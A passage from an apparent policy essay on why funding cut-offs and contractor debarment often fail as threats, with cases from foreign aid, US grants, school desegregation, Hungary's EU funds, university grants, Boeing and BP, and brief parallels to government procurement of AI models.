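The recipient first decides whether to meet the donor's conditions, and the donor then pays or refuses. Next, the company chooses its location. Last, the recipient awards the contract. The company gets it unless the donor refused to pay and the company stayed at home anyway.

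Suppose the contract is worth 20 to the company and moving abroad would cost it 8. The donor would lose 15 if the company left, and upholding the condition is worth 10 to the donor. If the donor refuses to pay, the company moves abroad to get the contract. The donor foresees that it would lose 15 to protect something worth 10, so it pays. The company foresees this too, and does not reform. This outcome requires both that the contract be worth more to the company than moving costs, and that the donor lose more from the company leaving than from giving up the condition. If moving cost the company 25, it would stay, and the donor could safely refuse.

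The donor in Villanger's model considers aid without reform wasted, and would enforce the condition if it were dealing with the recipient alone, so Villanger stresses that this is not a Samaritan's dilemma. The weakest part of the argument is the recipient's threat to withhold the contract. In the power-plant model, the recipient loses nothing by carrying out the threat, because it does not mind who builds the plant. In his companion paper, about a road contract, Villanger finds that the threat is not credible in a single round but can become credible if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely.

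His best evidence that third parties can work this way comes from private banking. An American loan officer described a $10 million loan to a Philippine construction company whose debts were seven times its equity. The company planned to buy equipment from an American manufacturer that kept large deposits at the bank. An executive of the manufacturer phoned to stress the deal's importance. Ten minutes later the bank's president called the loan officer to press for the loan, and the bank granted it. A valued client can thus get a lender to override its standards, but this manufacturer wanted a sale, and nothing suggests that the borrower had threatened anyone.

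If companies have an important influence on donors' decisions, breaches are likely to go unpunished most often where companies from the donor country hold or want contracts with the recipient government. Those companies would probably put less pressure on the donor to keep paying if it guaranteed them against non-payment. In AI procurement, a prime contractor that has built its product around one developer's model would be in a similar position. It would lose business if the government excluded that developer, and it could lobby for the payments to continue even if the developer didn't ask it to.

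Competition among donors can weaken aid conditions, partly because the recipient can reward leniency. In Villanger's model, when a second donor with its own company is added, the recipient can award contracts to companies from whichever country does not enforce its conditions. During the Cold War, the reward was political allegiance. The US State Department has described a policy of giving African countries enough aid to make turning to the Soviet bloc less attractive, and a recipient could profit by hinting at interest in the other side.

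The second reason is that one donor's money may be a small part of the total. Svensson cites a count in which the median recipient had 23 official donors in 2000. If ten donors each supply a tenth of a country's aid, one that stops paying cuts the total by at most a tenth, and by less if the others make up some of the difference. That donor also faces the dispute with the government alone, while all the donors benefit if the government reforms.

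On this account, conditions should work better where one donor dominates. Some writers have partly credited a dominant donor for the success of American aid to post-war Europe and of aid to Taiwan, South Korea and Botswana. The European case is weak evidence because the recipients also had skilled workers, experienced managers and competent civil services, which most later recipients lacked.

### What the payment records show

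Svensson's 2003 study of 200 structural adjustment programmes is one of the more direct measurements of whether donors punished broken promises. He reported in 2006 that the share of committed money a government received while the agreed reforms were due was uncorrelated with whether it carried them out. This is hard to reconcile with the common defence that donors punished breaches by paying late, since long delays would have reduced the share paid in that period.

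Svensson treated the result as preliminary evidence that officials pay to spend their budgets. But a donor worried about the poor, its earlier loans or its own companies might also have paid regardless of reform. So the result is good evidence that the threat was weak, but it does little to explain why. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) conclude more generally that theory and evidence are imperfectly matched in research on aid and institutions.

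Berlinschi (2014) cites Axel Dreher's finding that the World Bank almost never cancelled programmes, even when the breach was obvious. She also describes a series of loans between 1970 and 1997 that all required a smaller budget deficit, but the deficit stayed at 7 per cent of GDP.

The World Bank's figure of 50 per cent compliance is the share of conditions met, rather than of governments that complied. A government that met ten of its twenty conditions would count as half compliant, and cancelling its whole loan might be disproportionate. Long lists of conditions made this problem worse. CorpWatch's *Africa* quotes David Dollar, a World Bank researcher, as telling a reporter that "if you have 67 conditions then you have no conditions". He suggested cutting the list to about three.

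Paul Mosley, Jane Harrigan and John Toye treated the relationship between lender and recipient as bargaining. Villanger reports that in their model the recipient never fully meets the conditions it has accepted. If both sides expect this, a lender may ask for more than it hopes to get, and some of the recorded breaches would then be part of the bargain.

Half compliance can overstate how often the threat worked. Dollar and Svensson compared adjustment programmes across countries and found that reform depended largely on the recipient's own institutions and politics, so some governments that met their conditions would probably have made the same changes without them. Others made changes that did not last, which a check on the day of payment would miss. Paul Collier gives the example of Kenya, whose government made the same agricultural reform several times in return for World Bank aid and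 reversed it each time after the aid arrived.

Enforcement also varied with politics. In a 2004 study of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Africa, Randall Stone found that the Fund did suspend programmes when governments broke their conditions, but for less time if the country had influential patrons among the rich donors. In a 2009 study of World Bank adjustment loans, Christopher Kilby found that payments depended less on economic performance in countries aligned with the United States. These results suggest that the IMF and the World Bank could enforce conditions when their major shareholders did not mind, which favours the strategic explanation over one based on altruism or budget pressure alone.

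Sometimes donors did not know that anything was wrong. In Uganda, donors largely financed a programme of grants to primary schools, and the central budget records showed regular payments. Researchers then surveyed 250 schools and found that, from 1991 to 1995, they received on average only 13 per cent of the money the government had sent, and most received nothing. Local officials and politicians had taken the rest. The World Bank helped monitor the programme but had relied on the ministries' accounts. Even a donor ready to punish every breach would have done nothing, because it saw none. Delivery later improved without any donor having to cut off money. Svensson reports that the average share reaching schools rose to 80 per cent in 2001, after the government began publishing the payments in newspapers so that parents and head teachers could check them.

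Publicity can also make it risky for a donor's officials to keep paying. A survey of a similar programme in Tanzania in 2003–2004 found that schools received only about 20 per cent of the money for books. After the Norwegian news media reported this, Norway's auditor general investigated whether the Norwegian embassy had been wrong to keep releasing funds.

### Where conditions can still work

 

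Conditions can still have some influence despite these findings. Even with slippage of the kind that Mosley, Harrigan and Toye described, a donor that will never cancel a loan may be willing to withhold part of it. Suppose a loan is worth 50 to a government and everyone knows the donor would withhold at most a fifth of it after a breach. The government risks losing 10, so it will meet a condition that costs it 8 and ignore one that costs it 25. Such a donor would see its cheaper conditions met and its expensive ones broken, so its average compliance rate would be a poor guide to either.

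Some donors have withheld promised money, such as the budget support payments to African governments that O'Connell and colleagues discuss. Budget support goes straight into the recipient's treasury, so a donor can hold back one payment without abandoning a half-built road or dismissing a project's staff. That may make pausing budget support easier than cancelling a project.

Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments' Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, accepts that conditions will not produce lasting reform when a government is unwilling, but argues that donors can still influence policy through aid and its conditions. If he is right, conditions do more than threaten a cut-off, and they can help officials who already favour the reform.

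The domestic costs of reform matter too. *The failure of aid and adjustment policies in sub-Saharan Africa* uses a game in which donor and recipient each try to gain as much as they can. It predicts that governments will generally breach conditions without penalty unless someone compensates the losers from reform or the reforms prove effective. The paper names Uganda, Mauritius and Ghana as the three countries where donors' recommendations proved credible. Ghana is on that list even though it broke its conditions in 1992 and kept its money, so a country can do both and still have one of the better records of reform.

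In Taiwan's case, the end of aid was believable. In May 1964 the United States announced that its aid would stop after June 1965. Kanbur quotes a study of the programme which found that the government responded by promoting exports, sending trade missions abroad, easing controls on foreign trade and improving conditions for private investors. The aid was going to end whatever Taiwan did, so the cutoff was not a punishment. The announcement may have worked by removing the implicit tax in Svensson's model, because a country that expects no further aid keeps the full benefit of its own reforms.

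Taiwan could also manage without the money by then, and according to the study, the gradual reduction had helped. Mozambique could not have managed without aid in the early 1990s, when foreign grants came to about 35 per cent of its GDP and all forms of aid together to 60 per cent or more. Kanbur judged that a sharp withdrawal would clearly have led to major turmoil, so a donor would have had trouble making such a threat believable.

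## Cutting off states, member countries and universities

The US government has much the same trouble with its states that aid donors have with poor countries. It pays for many programmes that state and local governments run, such as Medicaid, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2013, these grants took up almost 16 per cent of the federal budget and covered nearly a quarter of state and local spending. *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes* (Pasachoff, 2014) describes states that accepted the money and then broke its terms. Some wrongly stopped food stamps for tens of thousands of people, and others limited how often Medicaid patients could visit an emergency room.

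An agency that finds a breach usually starts by offering advice or negotiating. It can then demand repayment of misspent money or supervise the state more closely. If these steps fail, it can withhold some or all of the grant, but it normally has to give written notice and offer a hearing first, and the state can challenge the decision in court. The political scientist V. O. Key wrote in 1937 that agencies had rarely used the "formidable weapon" of withholding grants, and Pasachoff found that they still rarely did in 2014. Federal officials threatened to cut off funding to the schools in Oakland, California, in 1993, after the district had been breaking the rules for seventeen years.

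### Why agencies hold back

Derthick (1970), in *The Influence of Federal Grants*, studied how federal officials used the Social Security Act of 1935 to reshape public assistance in Massachusetts. Pasachoff cites the book for several of the usual explanations of why agencies rarely withhold money. Suppose federal officials want a state to hire trained welfare workers and the state refuses. Stopping the grant would take money from the poor families the officials want to help. The officials would also lose their say in how the state runs its programme, and they could weaken the state's welfare department, which is often their best ally against a reluctant governor or legislature. The state's members of Congress, who vote on the agency's budget, could also complain.

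A ministry unhappy with one AI model may be able to buy another, but an agency that cuts off a state usually has no other state government to run the programme there. The value of stopping, w in the credibility test, is therefore low even if the agency cares a lot about the condition. Thompson (2013) cites Helen Ingram's 1977 work as an example of research that treated grants as a bargain between two governments with fairly equal power, rather than as orders from a superior. The federal government brings money to this bargain, and the state brings its staff and cooperation.

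How much an agency loses by cutting off funds also depends on the type of grant. ACUS's *Enforcement of Standards in Federal Grant-in-Aid Programs* (1971) explains that a state with an approved plan has a right to its share of a formula grant, which Congress divides among all the states. Project grants leave officials more discretion over whom to fund. An agency that drops one housing project can give the money to another applicant, so dropping it should be easier than cutting off a state's welfare programme.

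### Pasachoff's case for more cut-offs

Pasachoff argues that agencies should threaten cut-offs more often, and she takes on four arguments against doing so.

The first is that cut-offs hurt the people the grant serves. Pasachoff replies that an agency can often withhold a small percentage, or only the money for the disputed activity, and pay it once the state complies. If the state's administrators are the problem, the agency can sometimes send money directly to local bodies. In some programmes it can give the withheld money to other states, whose residents then gain. She adds that people already suffer when a state breaks the rules, and that an agency known to avoid cut-offs lets this continue. Other remedies can also hurt them, since a state that has to repay misspent funds or pay damages may cut services.

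These points weaken the objection most where the agency can withhold part of the grant and the state wants the rest. They weaken it less if the state would rather give up the grant than comply. When a court ordered the District of Columbia to comply with the conditions of a grant for educating homeless children, the District gave up the grant. That order came from a private lawsuit, but Pasachoff notes that any form of enforcement carries this risk, so an agency with good legal tools can still lose the programme it was trying to improve.

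The next argument is that Washington should respect the states' independence. Pasachoff thinks it more respectful to hold a state to an agreement it chose to make. Many breaches come from poor management, not from a policy the state wants to defend. Where a state does object to the policy, a public dispute can show voters who is responsible for it. A neighbouring state may also want enforcement, for example if it is downstream of a state that has neglected its water pollution duties. She thinks much of the case for state independence is really a case against attaching the condition.

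Critics also doubt that agencies have the staff or the inclination to cut anyone off, since grant offices exist to hand out money. Pasachoff points out that enforcement is the job of inspectors general and civil rights offices. State officials sometimes welcome a federal threat because it helps them get their own legislature to act. An agency also doesn't need enough staff to pursue every breach, because punishing one state can make others more careful. In the credibility test, this effect is D, the value of future compliance. Suppose that withholding money does 30 units of harm in one state and leads ten others to improve their programmes by 4 units each. The total gain of 40 exceeds the harm of 30, so the agency should withhold the money, although people in the first state may be worse off.

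The last argument is that a state can seek political help from its members of Congress, the White House and other agencies with programmes in the state. Pasachoff answers that companies and states can lobby against lawsuits and fines in the same way, and that political alliances shift. In 2012 the Education Department refused to exempt California and Iowa from parts of a federal education law, and neither state sued. This is her least convincing reply, because even if politics obstructs every kind of enforcement equally, it still obstructs cut-offs. She acknowledges that researchers have little evidence about what agency officials believe, so her article is more convincing on whether officials could make more use of the threat than on whether they would.

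### School desegregation in the South

Schools in the American South provide the best evidence that a funding threat can work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, but ten years later less than 1 per cent of black pupils in the average Southern district went to school with any white pupils. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then banned discrimination in programmes that received federal money. The Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 created large grants, known as Title I, for districts with poor children, so districts had much more federal money to lose if they stayed segregated.

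A district could qualify for the money by following a court's desegregation order or by submitting its own plan that met guidelines from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). In 1965 a district could meet the guidelines by transferring a handful of black pupils to white schools. Under the 1966 guidelines, HEW expected districts that had transferred 8 or 9 per cent of their black pupils the year before to double that share, and those that had transferred 4 or 5 per cent to triple it. Districts also had to start integrating their teaching staff.

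HEW could defer payments to a district that fell short. Before terminating them, it had to seek voluntary compliance, offer a hearing, make a formal finding, report to Congress and wait thirty days. It also had to submit its cases to the Justice Department, which pursued only some of them. Even so, HEW had deferred or terminated funds for more than 20 per cent of Southern districts by 1966.

Cascio, Gordon and colleagues (2009), in *Paying for Progress*, estimated how much the money mattered. Their model has a white school board that values both spending per pupil, e, and segregation, s, the share of black pupils in all-black schools. Let l and m be local and state revenue per pupil, f the federal grant, and λ the cost of maintaining segregation, such as fighting lawsuits. If s* is the most segregation that HEW will accept, the board can spend

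e = l + m + f − λs if s ≤ s*

e = l + m − λs if s > s*

A board loses the whole grant, f, if its segregation is even slightly above the threshold s*, and it gets nothing extra for reducing segregation further below s*. Boards that respond to the grant should therefore desegregate just enough to receive it.

This is hard to test because districts with more to lose may have differed in other ways. The researchers used a quirk of the Title I formula, which multiplied a district's number of poor children by half the state's average spending per pupil. Suppose 30 per cent of pupils are poor in each of two districts in different states. If one state spends $2,000 per pupil and the other $1,000, the first district can lose $300 per pupil and the second only $150. States also differed in their politics, so the researchers compared the gap between poorer and richer districts in high-spending states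 with the same gap in low-spending states.

In their sample of 916 districts, every extra $100 of funding at risk per pupil, in 2007 dollars, made a district about 8 percentage points less likely to have under 2 per cent of its black pupils in desegregated schools. The districts that rose above this level mostly moved to between 2 and 6 per cent. The researchers found no significant effect at higher levels, which suggests that districts did about as much as they had to. They also found no significant link between the size of the later grants and pupil desegregation in 1964, before the grants existed, which makes it less likely that the districts with more at risk were simply more willing to desegregate.

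The average district stood to lose $277 per pupil in 1966. The researchers estimated that moving the average district past token desegregation would have taken about $1,200 per pupil, or 72 per cent of average spending per pupil. The threat was too small to move many districts, but it did move others, and the researchers credit it with about 36 per cent of the shift away from token desegregation between 1964 and 1966.

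The $1,200 figure may overstate how much boards cared about segregation, because they could not be sure that HEW would act. If a board saw a one-in-two chance of losing its grant, each $100 at risk counted as $50, and the true price would be nearer $600. Enforcement was certainly incomplete. In South Carolina, the one state with the necessary data, the threat was weak, because HEW deferred funds for only about 28 per cent of the districts that seemed to fall short. The assurance was good, because every district that met the guidelines got its money on time.

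Recipients and their allies also found ways to weaken the threat. Alabama's governor, George Wallace, used state money to replace what districts lost by defying the law. Some districts sought court orders because these automatically counted as compliance, and a federal appeals court observed that many of these districts "had not moved an inch toward desegregation". In October 1965, HEW withheld about $30 million from Chicago's schools. The city's mayor, Richard Daley, an important ally of President Lyndon Johnson, protested to Johnson, and HEW released the money within a week.

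Even the small changes in 1966 had some lasting effects. Each extra $100 at risk that year made a district about 10 percentage points less likely to be under a court order in 1970, although such districts were no more desegregated by then. HEW's guidelines also gave judges a standard for their own orders, and those orders later brought about far more desegregation than the grants had. From 1969, President Richard Nixon's administration stopped enforcing the funding threat, although the same law was still in force.

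### When a threat becomes coercion

If $277 per pupil was too little for many districts, the government could put more money at risk, but the Constitution limits how far Congress can go with states. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* explains that Congress can attach conditions unrelated to how a state spends the grant, and often does so to get states to adopt its preferred policies. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota stood to lose only 5 per cent of its money under certain highway programmes, which the Court considered encouragement rather than compulsion. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

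The Court reached the opposite result in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 had extended Medicaid to more low-income adults, and a state that refused to take part could lose all its Medicaid money, including what it already received for existing patients. That money came to more than 10 per cent of a typical state's budget. Seven of the nine justices found the threat unconstitutionally coercive. States could then refuse the expansion and keep their existing funding, and ten were still doing so in 2025.

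Pasachoff reads the decision as setting three requirements, all of which a state has to meet to show coercion:

- The condition threatens money for a separate, independent programme.
- The state did not have enough notice of the condition when it first accepted that money.
- The sum is so large that the state has no real choice.

She thinks that hardly any other federal grant would fail this test, because most conditions concern the programme they fund and no other grant is nearly as large as Medicaid. Pasachoff (2013) even suggested that the ruling might lead to more enforcement of grant conditions.

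The justices did not ask whether the threat was credible, in the sense that the health secretary would actually have carried it out. Nothing indicated that she would have taken away a state's entire Medicaid grant, and there were strong reasons to expect she would not, since millions of poor patients would have lost their insurance. The largest threats can therefore be both unlawful and hard to believe. A moderate threat, such as to withhold 5 per cent of a grant, avoids both problems but will only change behaviour that is fairly easy to change.

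States have this protection because the Constitution treats them as sovereign. Pasachoff thinks courts are unlikely to extend it to cities or school districts, and a company could not rely on it either. Private recipients have other protections, including the right to free speech.

### Hungary's frozen funds

The European Union (EU) pays large sums to its poorer members, but many of its important decisions require all 27 governments to agree. A country that loses its funding can therefore retaliate by blocking another decision. Hungary under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán shows how this affects attempts to cut funding.

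A 2020 EU regulation lets the Council, where the member governments meet, suspend payments to a country if its breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. No single country can veto a suspension. Hungary and Poland challenged the regulation, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in February 2022. The court accepted that the EU may protect its budget this way, provided there is a genuine link between the breach and the budget.

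The European Commission proposed suspending about €7.5 billion in EU funding for Hungary because of corruption risks there. In December 2022 the Council of the EU suspended €6.3 billion. In the same round of negotiations, Hungary dropped its objections to an €18 billion loan for Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. The official reason for the smaller suspension was that the Commission had found some progress on Hungary's promised reforms, so it is hard to tell how much Hungary's veto contributed to the reduction.

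The EU held back other money under separate rules. Hungary could not draw on most of its pandemic recovery fund until it met 27 requirements. It also could not claim about €22 billion of regional development money until it met conditions on judicial independence, academic freedom and other rights. Hungary passed a judicial reform in May 2023, and on 13 December the Commission decided that the reform satisfied the condition on judicial independence. Hungary could then claim up to €10.2 billion.

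EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to block. He left the room, and the other 26 agreed to the talks without his vote. But that night he blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine, and he did not give way until February 2024. The Commission said it had released Hungary's funds because the country had changed its laws. Many members of the European Parliament suspected a deal because of the timing, and in March 2024 the Parliament sued the Commission. In February 2026 an advocate general advised the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision, concluding that it had released the funds before all the required reforms were in force and being applied.

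The suspected deal is difficult to prove or rule out, because the payment could be explained in two ways. Hungary had made a real change to its courts, which is what conditional funding is supposed to reward, but the EU also needed Hungary's vote that week. Either way, other governments could see that the money arrived when the vote mattered most, and this could weaken the EU's next threat.

The EU kept much of Hungary's funding frozen. The 2022 suspension remained in place, and at the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion because it had not met the conditions within the two years allowed. The deadline helped the EU because the money expired automatically. The EU did not have to win a new vote to take it away, and Hungary could not gain by blocking one.

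### Cutting off university research

The Trump administration had few of these problems when it cut off funding to American universities in 2025. It accused several of tolerating antisemitism or running unlawful diversity programmes, and stopped their research money before negotiating with them. In March it cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University. In April it froze about $2.2 billion in funding for Harvard within hours of the university refusing a list of demands about its governance, hiring and admissions.

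Universities had good reason to believe threats to cut their funding. The government's own offices do not depend on university research to operate, and the harm to the country, such as a missing treatment or a scientist who moved abroad, may take years to appear. The administration also wanted a confrontation with universities, and many of its supporters disliked them, so cutting funding had political benefits. Low dependence made the cuts easier, but earlier governments had depended on universities just as little and had not cut funding on this scale because they had less desire to do so.

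Many universities gave in. Columbia agreed in July to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle claims of discrimination against employees, and regained most of its grants. Brown University promised $50 million over ten years for job training in Rhode Island. In November Cornell agreed to pay the government $30 million and invest another $30 million in farming research, and Northwestern agreed to pay $75 million.

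Columbia's case also shows that a threat can be credible without any assurance that complying will end the punishment. The university accepted many of the government's demands in March, but the government did not restore the money until the two sides settled four months later. Other universities could see that early concessions might not be enough, which may have made fighting in court more attractive to Harvard.

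Harvard won its first case in September 2025, when a federal judge, Allison Burroughs, ruled that the government had violated Harvard's right to free speech and ignored the procedures that the Civil Rights Act requires before cutting off funds. HEW had to follow the same procedures with Southern school districts. The government appealed. In California, another judge ordered the government to restore suspended grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, and later barred it from using funding threats to force changes on the wider university system.

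Presidents had used vague conditions before. Hills (2026), in *Ending the “Woke” Wars*, considers Nixon's affirmative action rules for federal contractors about as vague as the orders against "illegal DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes). But courts have less settled law to apply when the condition comes from the president. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) points out that courts developed their limits on using funding as leverage in cases about conditions that Congress had written into statutes.

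The court in which a recipient must sue can matter as much as the strength of its case. In August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that challenges to the termination of health research grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot order an agency to keep funding a project. According to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), the Supreme Court's first responses to the wider funding disputes largely tried to send them there too. A laboratory that wins compensation years later may already have lost its staff, so a university with a strong legal case can still have reason to settle.

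## Punishing suppliers the government depends on

An agency that punishes a contractor may lose a product it uses every day, which isn't a risk when it freezes university grants. US law gives agencies several ways to punish a contractor, from a bad rating on one contract to a ban on new contracts with the whole executive branch.

| Measure | Who decides | What they must find | How long it lasts |
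|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance rating | The office managing the contract | The work fell short of the contract | Counts in later awards for about three years |
| Finding that a company is not "responsible" | The contracting officer for a new award | The company has not shown that it can do the work and has a sound record | That award only |
| Termination for default | The contracting officer | The company failed to perform | Ends that contract |
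| Suspension | The agency's suspending and debarring official | Adequate evidence of serious misconduct, and a need to act at once | Up to 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask, and longer once legal proceedings begin |
| Debarment | The same official | A conviction or civil judgment, or misconduct that was more likely than not | Usually up to three years |

The first three measures concern a single contract or award. Officials choosing a supplier weigh its past ratings alongside price and technical quality, so a company with poor ratings can still win if it has no rivals or its rivals are worse. If the government terminates a contract for default, the company may have to pay the extra cost of buying elsewhere. If the company appeals and wins, the tribunal normally treats the termination as one for convenience.

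Suspension and debarment shut a company out of new contracts with every executive agency and most federal grants and loans. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4*, a company has 30 days to answer a proposed debarment, but the exclusion starts as soon as an agency proposes it. The company then has to prove that it is responsible enough to keep doing business with the government.

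None of the listed causes mentions AI safety. If a developer deliberately skipped tests it had promised in a contract, an agency could call this a wilful failure to perform. If the promise appeared only in the developer's safety policy, the agency would have to rely on a general clause covering anything serious enough to affect the company's "present responsibility". The official should also consider whether the company reported the problem itself, cooperated with investigators and improved its controls. A developer that admitted missing a test and hired more testers would have a good case for keeping its contracts.

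The ban also has gaps. Agencies can let a debarred company finish its existing contracts, though they normally can't extend them. Other contractors can still buy off-the-shelf commercial products from it, unless the agency has to approve the subcontract. A debarred AI developer's products might therefore still reach the government inside another company's software.

An agency head can waive the ban by stating in writing a compelling reason to deal with the company. The first example of such a reason in the Pentagon's version of the rule, the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *209.405 Effect of listing*, is that nobody else can provide the product. The waiver is therefore easiest to use for the suppliers the government depends on most. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports that government auditors counted 14 Defense Department waivers in fiscal years 2009 to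 2011. ISDC's *Compelling Reasons Determinations* explains that civilian agencies do not have to publish their waivers, so the total for the whole government is unknown.

### The "too big to debar" argument

Stevenson and Wagoner (2011), in *FCPA Sanctions*, argue that the US government depends too heavily on a few large contractors to exclude them for bribing foreign officials, which the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) prohibits. A fine deters little if it is small compared with the contract the bribe won and the company will probably not be caught. Debarment, the loss of all new government business, would hurt far more, but they found that agencies never used it against companies that broke this law.

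Stevenson and Wagoner's main example is BAE Systems, a British defence company that pleaded guilty in March 2010 and paid a fine of about $400 million. US agencies awarded it $6.6 billion in contracts in fiscal year 2010. Prosecutors had charged BAE with making false statements instead of bribery, which spared it the automatic ban on public contracts that European Union law imposes for corruption. Stevenson and Wagoner say this choice also protected BAE from debarment in the United States.

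That last point is doubtful, because a conviction for false statements is itself a ground for debarment under US rules. US agencies could have debarred BAE but did not. The comparison between the fine and the contracts is also less damning than it looks, because the plea came five months into the fiscal year, after some of the contracts had been awarded, and the Justice Department said that none of the crimes involved BAE's American subsidiary.

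Broader counts support the argument better than the BAE case does. Stevenson and Wagoner cite a POGO study of the 43 largest contractors, many of which had repeatedly broken the law. Between 1990 and 2002 the government suspended only one of them, for five days. In 2012 McGlinchey's *BP Temporarily Banned from New Contracts with U.S. Government* counted four suspensions and no debarments among the top 100 contractors, which had paid more than $25 billion in penalties over fifteen years. Other countries have been just as reluctant. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the “Too Big to Debar” Problem a Problem?* (2015) cites an international study of 427 foreign bribery cases, of which two led to debarment.

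Stevenson and Wagoner think that when agencies keep buying from large companies that break the law, smaller rivals win less work, which leaves the government with fewer alternatives next time. One in four federal requests for proposals already drew only one bid. They propose spreading contracts among more suppliers to make the threat of debarment credible.

In 2010 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to propose debarring any company found to have broken the bribery law, unless the agency waived the requirement. The Senate never voted on it. The Justice Department objected to automatic debarment because it would give companies less reason to report their own misconduct. It would also give AI developers less reason to publish their safety failures, which is often how those failures come to light.

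### Boeing's rockets

In 1998 the US Air Force divided its satellite launches between two new rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V. The Air Force later found that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition. On 24 July 2003 it suspended three Boeing business units from new contracts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003). It also moved seven of Boeing's 19 launches to Lockheed and disqualified Boeing from three other launches.

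The Air Force could do this because it had a second supplier, Lockheed. To make Lockheed more useful, it let the company upgrade a launch site at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where the Air Force planned to launch the three disputed missions.

That site was not ready in time for every mission. On 30 September, less than ten weeks after the suspension, the Air Force gave Boeing a contract to launch a spy satellite from Vandenberg in 2005. *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, 2003) explains that only Boeing could meet the mission's requirements. POGO found that the Air Force waived the suspension at least twice.

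The suspension ended in March 2005 after 20 months, the longest for a major defence contractor according to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. Boeing had to accept a retired general as an outside compliance officer, and the Air Force could bring the suspension back if Boeing was indicted or new evidence emerged.

The timing suited both sides. SpaceNews' *U.S. Air Force Lifts Boeing Suspension With Conditions* reported that Boeing could now compete for the next 18 to 24 launches the Air Force would award. FlightGlobal's *Manufacturer free to bid for launch contracts after 20-month ban is lifted* reported that the acting Air Force secretary, Peter Teets, called it "imperative" to have two proven launch systems. The Air Force had been able to punish Boeing because it had another supplier, but excluding Boeing permanently would have left it with only one.

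Losing ten launches was a real punishment for Boeing. Most of the loss was existing work that the Air Force moved to a competitor, and it announced the move on the same day as the suspension. A buyer with two suppliers can shift work between them in stages without giving up either. That option disappeared in December 2006, when Boeing and Lockheed merged their government launch businesses into a single company, United Launch Alliance.

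### BP's fuel

The British oil company BP was a large supplier of fuel to the US military when its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), taking the lead for the whole government, suspended BP and its affiliates from new federal contracts on 28 November 2012, two weeks after BP agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges (EPA, *BP Temporarily Suspended from New Contracts with the Federal Government*, 2012).

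The Pentagon, unlike the EPA, needed BP's fuel. In fiscal 2011, BP sold about $1.4 billion worth to the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the military's fuel, according to the Center for Public Integrity. POGO's *EPA Sends a Message With BP Suspension* says the EPA tried to exclude BP in 2009 over earlier accidents but backed off under pressure from the Pentagon. Jeanne Pascal, the EPA lawyer who reviewed BP's record, has given much the same account. In the credibility test, an official whose agency doesn't use the product faces a higher w than one whose agency does, and so can act more easily, unless the agencies that use it can block the action.

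By 2012 the users had not stopped the suspension, and it cost BP business. Bloomberg's *BP Is Biggest Loser Among U.S. Government Contractors* reported that the Defense Logistics Agency let three contracts originally worth $2.15 billion expire. When BP sued in August 2013, it was missing out on new fuel contracts worth up to $1.9 billion, according to the Associated Press's *BP sues to get new contracts after oil spill* (2013). In most places the military could buy fuel from other companies.

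Nine days after the suspension, the Defense Logistics Agency approved fuel purchases from BP at airports where nobody else sold it. One was the Mihail Kogălniceanu airport in Romania, a stop for American military transport planes. In 2013 the agency requested permission, in its *Compelling Reasons Determination Request*, to sign a new three-year contract there, worth about $17.4 million. The only alternative it considered was to keep buying from BP without a contract, which would have cost 25 cents more per gallon, or about $1.16 million more over three years. The agency also worried about running short of fuel if the airport became a main transit hub. Its headquarters approved the request on 28 August.

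The government would therefore have kept dealing with BP at the airport even if it had refused this waiver. Refusing would have raised the cost by about 7 per cent, and BP would have received the extra money.

The EPA lifted the suspension in March 2014 under a deal in which BP dropped its lawsuit and accepted five years of safety, ethics and governance requirements, with an independent auditor. PBS's *Ban lifted, BP can resume work* noted that the government was about to offer oil and gas leases on more than 40 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA lifts ban on BP winning federal contracts* (2014) that the deal let a repeat offender "off the hook".

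It is hard to say how much the suspension itself achieved. BP said the agreement's requirements included those from its plea deal, which it would have had to meet anyway. But the EPA got BP to accept outside checks as a condition of new contracts, which is more than it managed in 2009.

### Protecting the buyer

Supporters of the present system say the "too big to debar" criticism misunderstands the purpose of debarment. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies may suspend or debar companies only to protect the government, "not for purposes of punishment". *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?*, by practitioners at Sheppard Mullin, calls debarment a forward-looking remedy and rejects using it to increase the penalty for past crimes. On this view, an agency that keeps buying from a large company after it has reformed is following the rules. If fines are too low to deter bribery,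 the government can raise them without giving up a supplier.

This is a good reply to the claim that every serious offender should lose its contracts, but it also means that debarment is poorly designed for enforcing promises. Under the rules, an official should not debar a company for the sake of D, the effect on other suppliers, and should lift the ban once the company has put things right, even if a longer ban would do more to deter its rivals. In practice, officials do think about deterrence. When Teets suspended Boeing, he said "we hope all contractors will take note".

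Agencies don't generally find it difficult to exclude suppliers, either. In fiscal year 2020 they reported 415 suspensions, 1,317 proposed debarments and 1,256 debarments, according to official figures in Bradley (2022). The totals overlap because a company can go through all three stages, and they include individuals as well as firms. McGlinchey says the companies that lose their federal business this way are mostly small.

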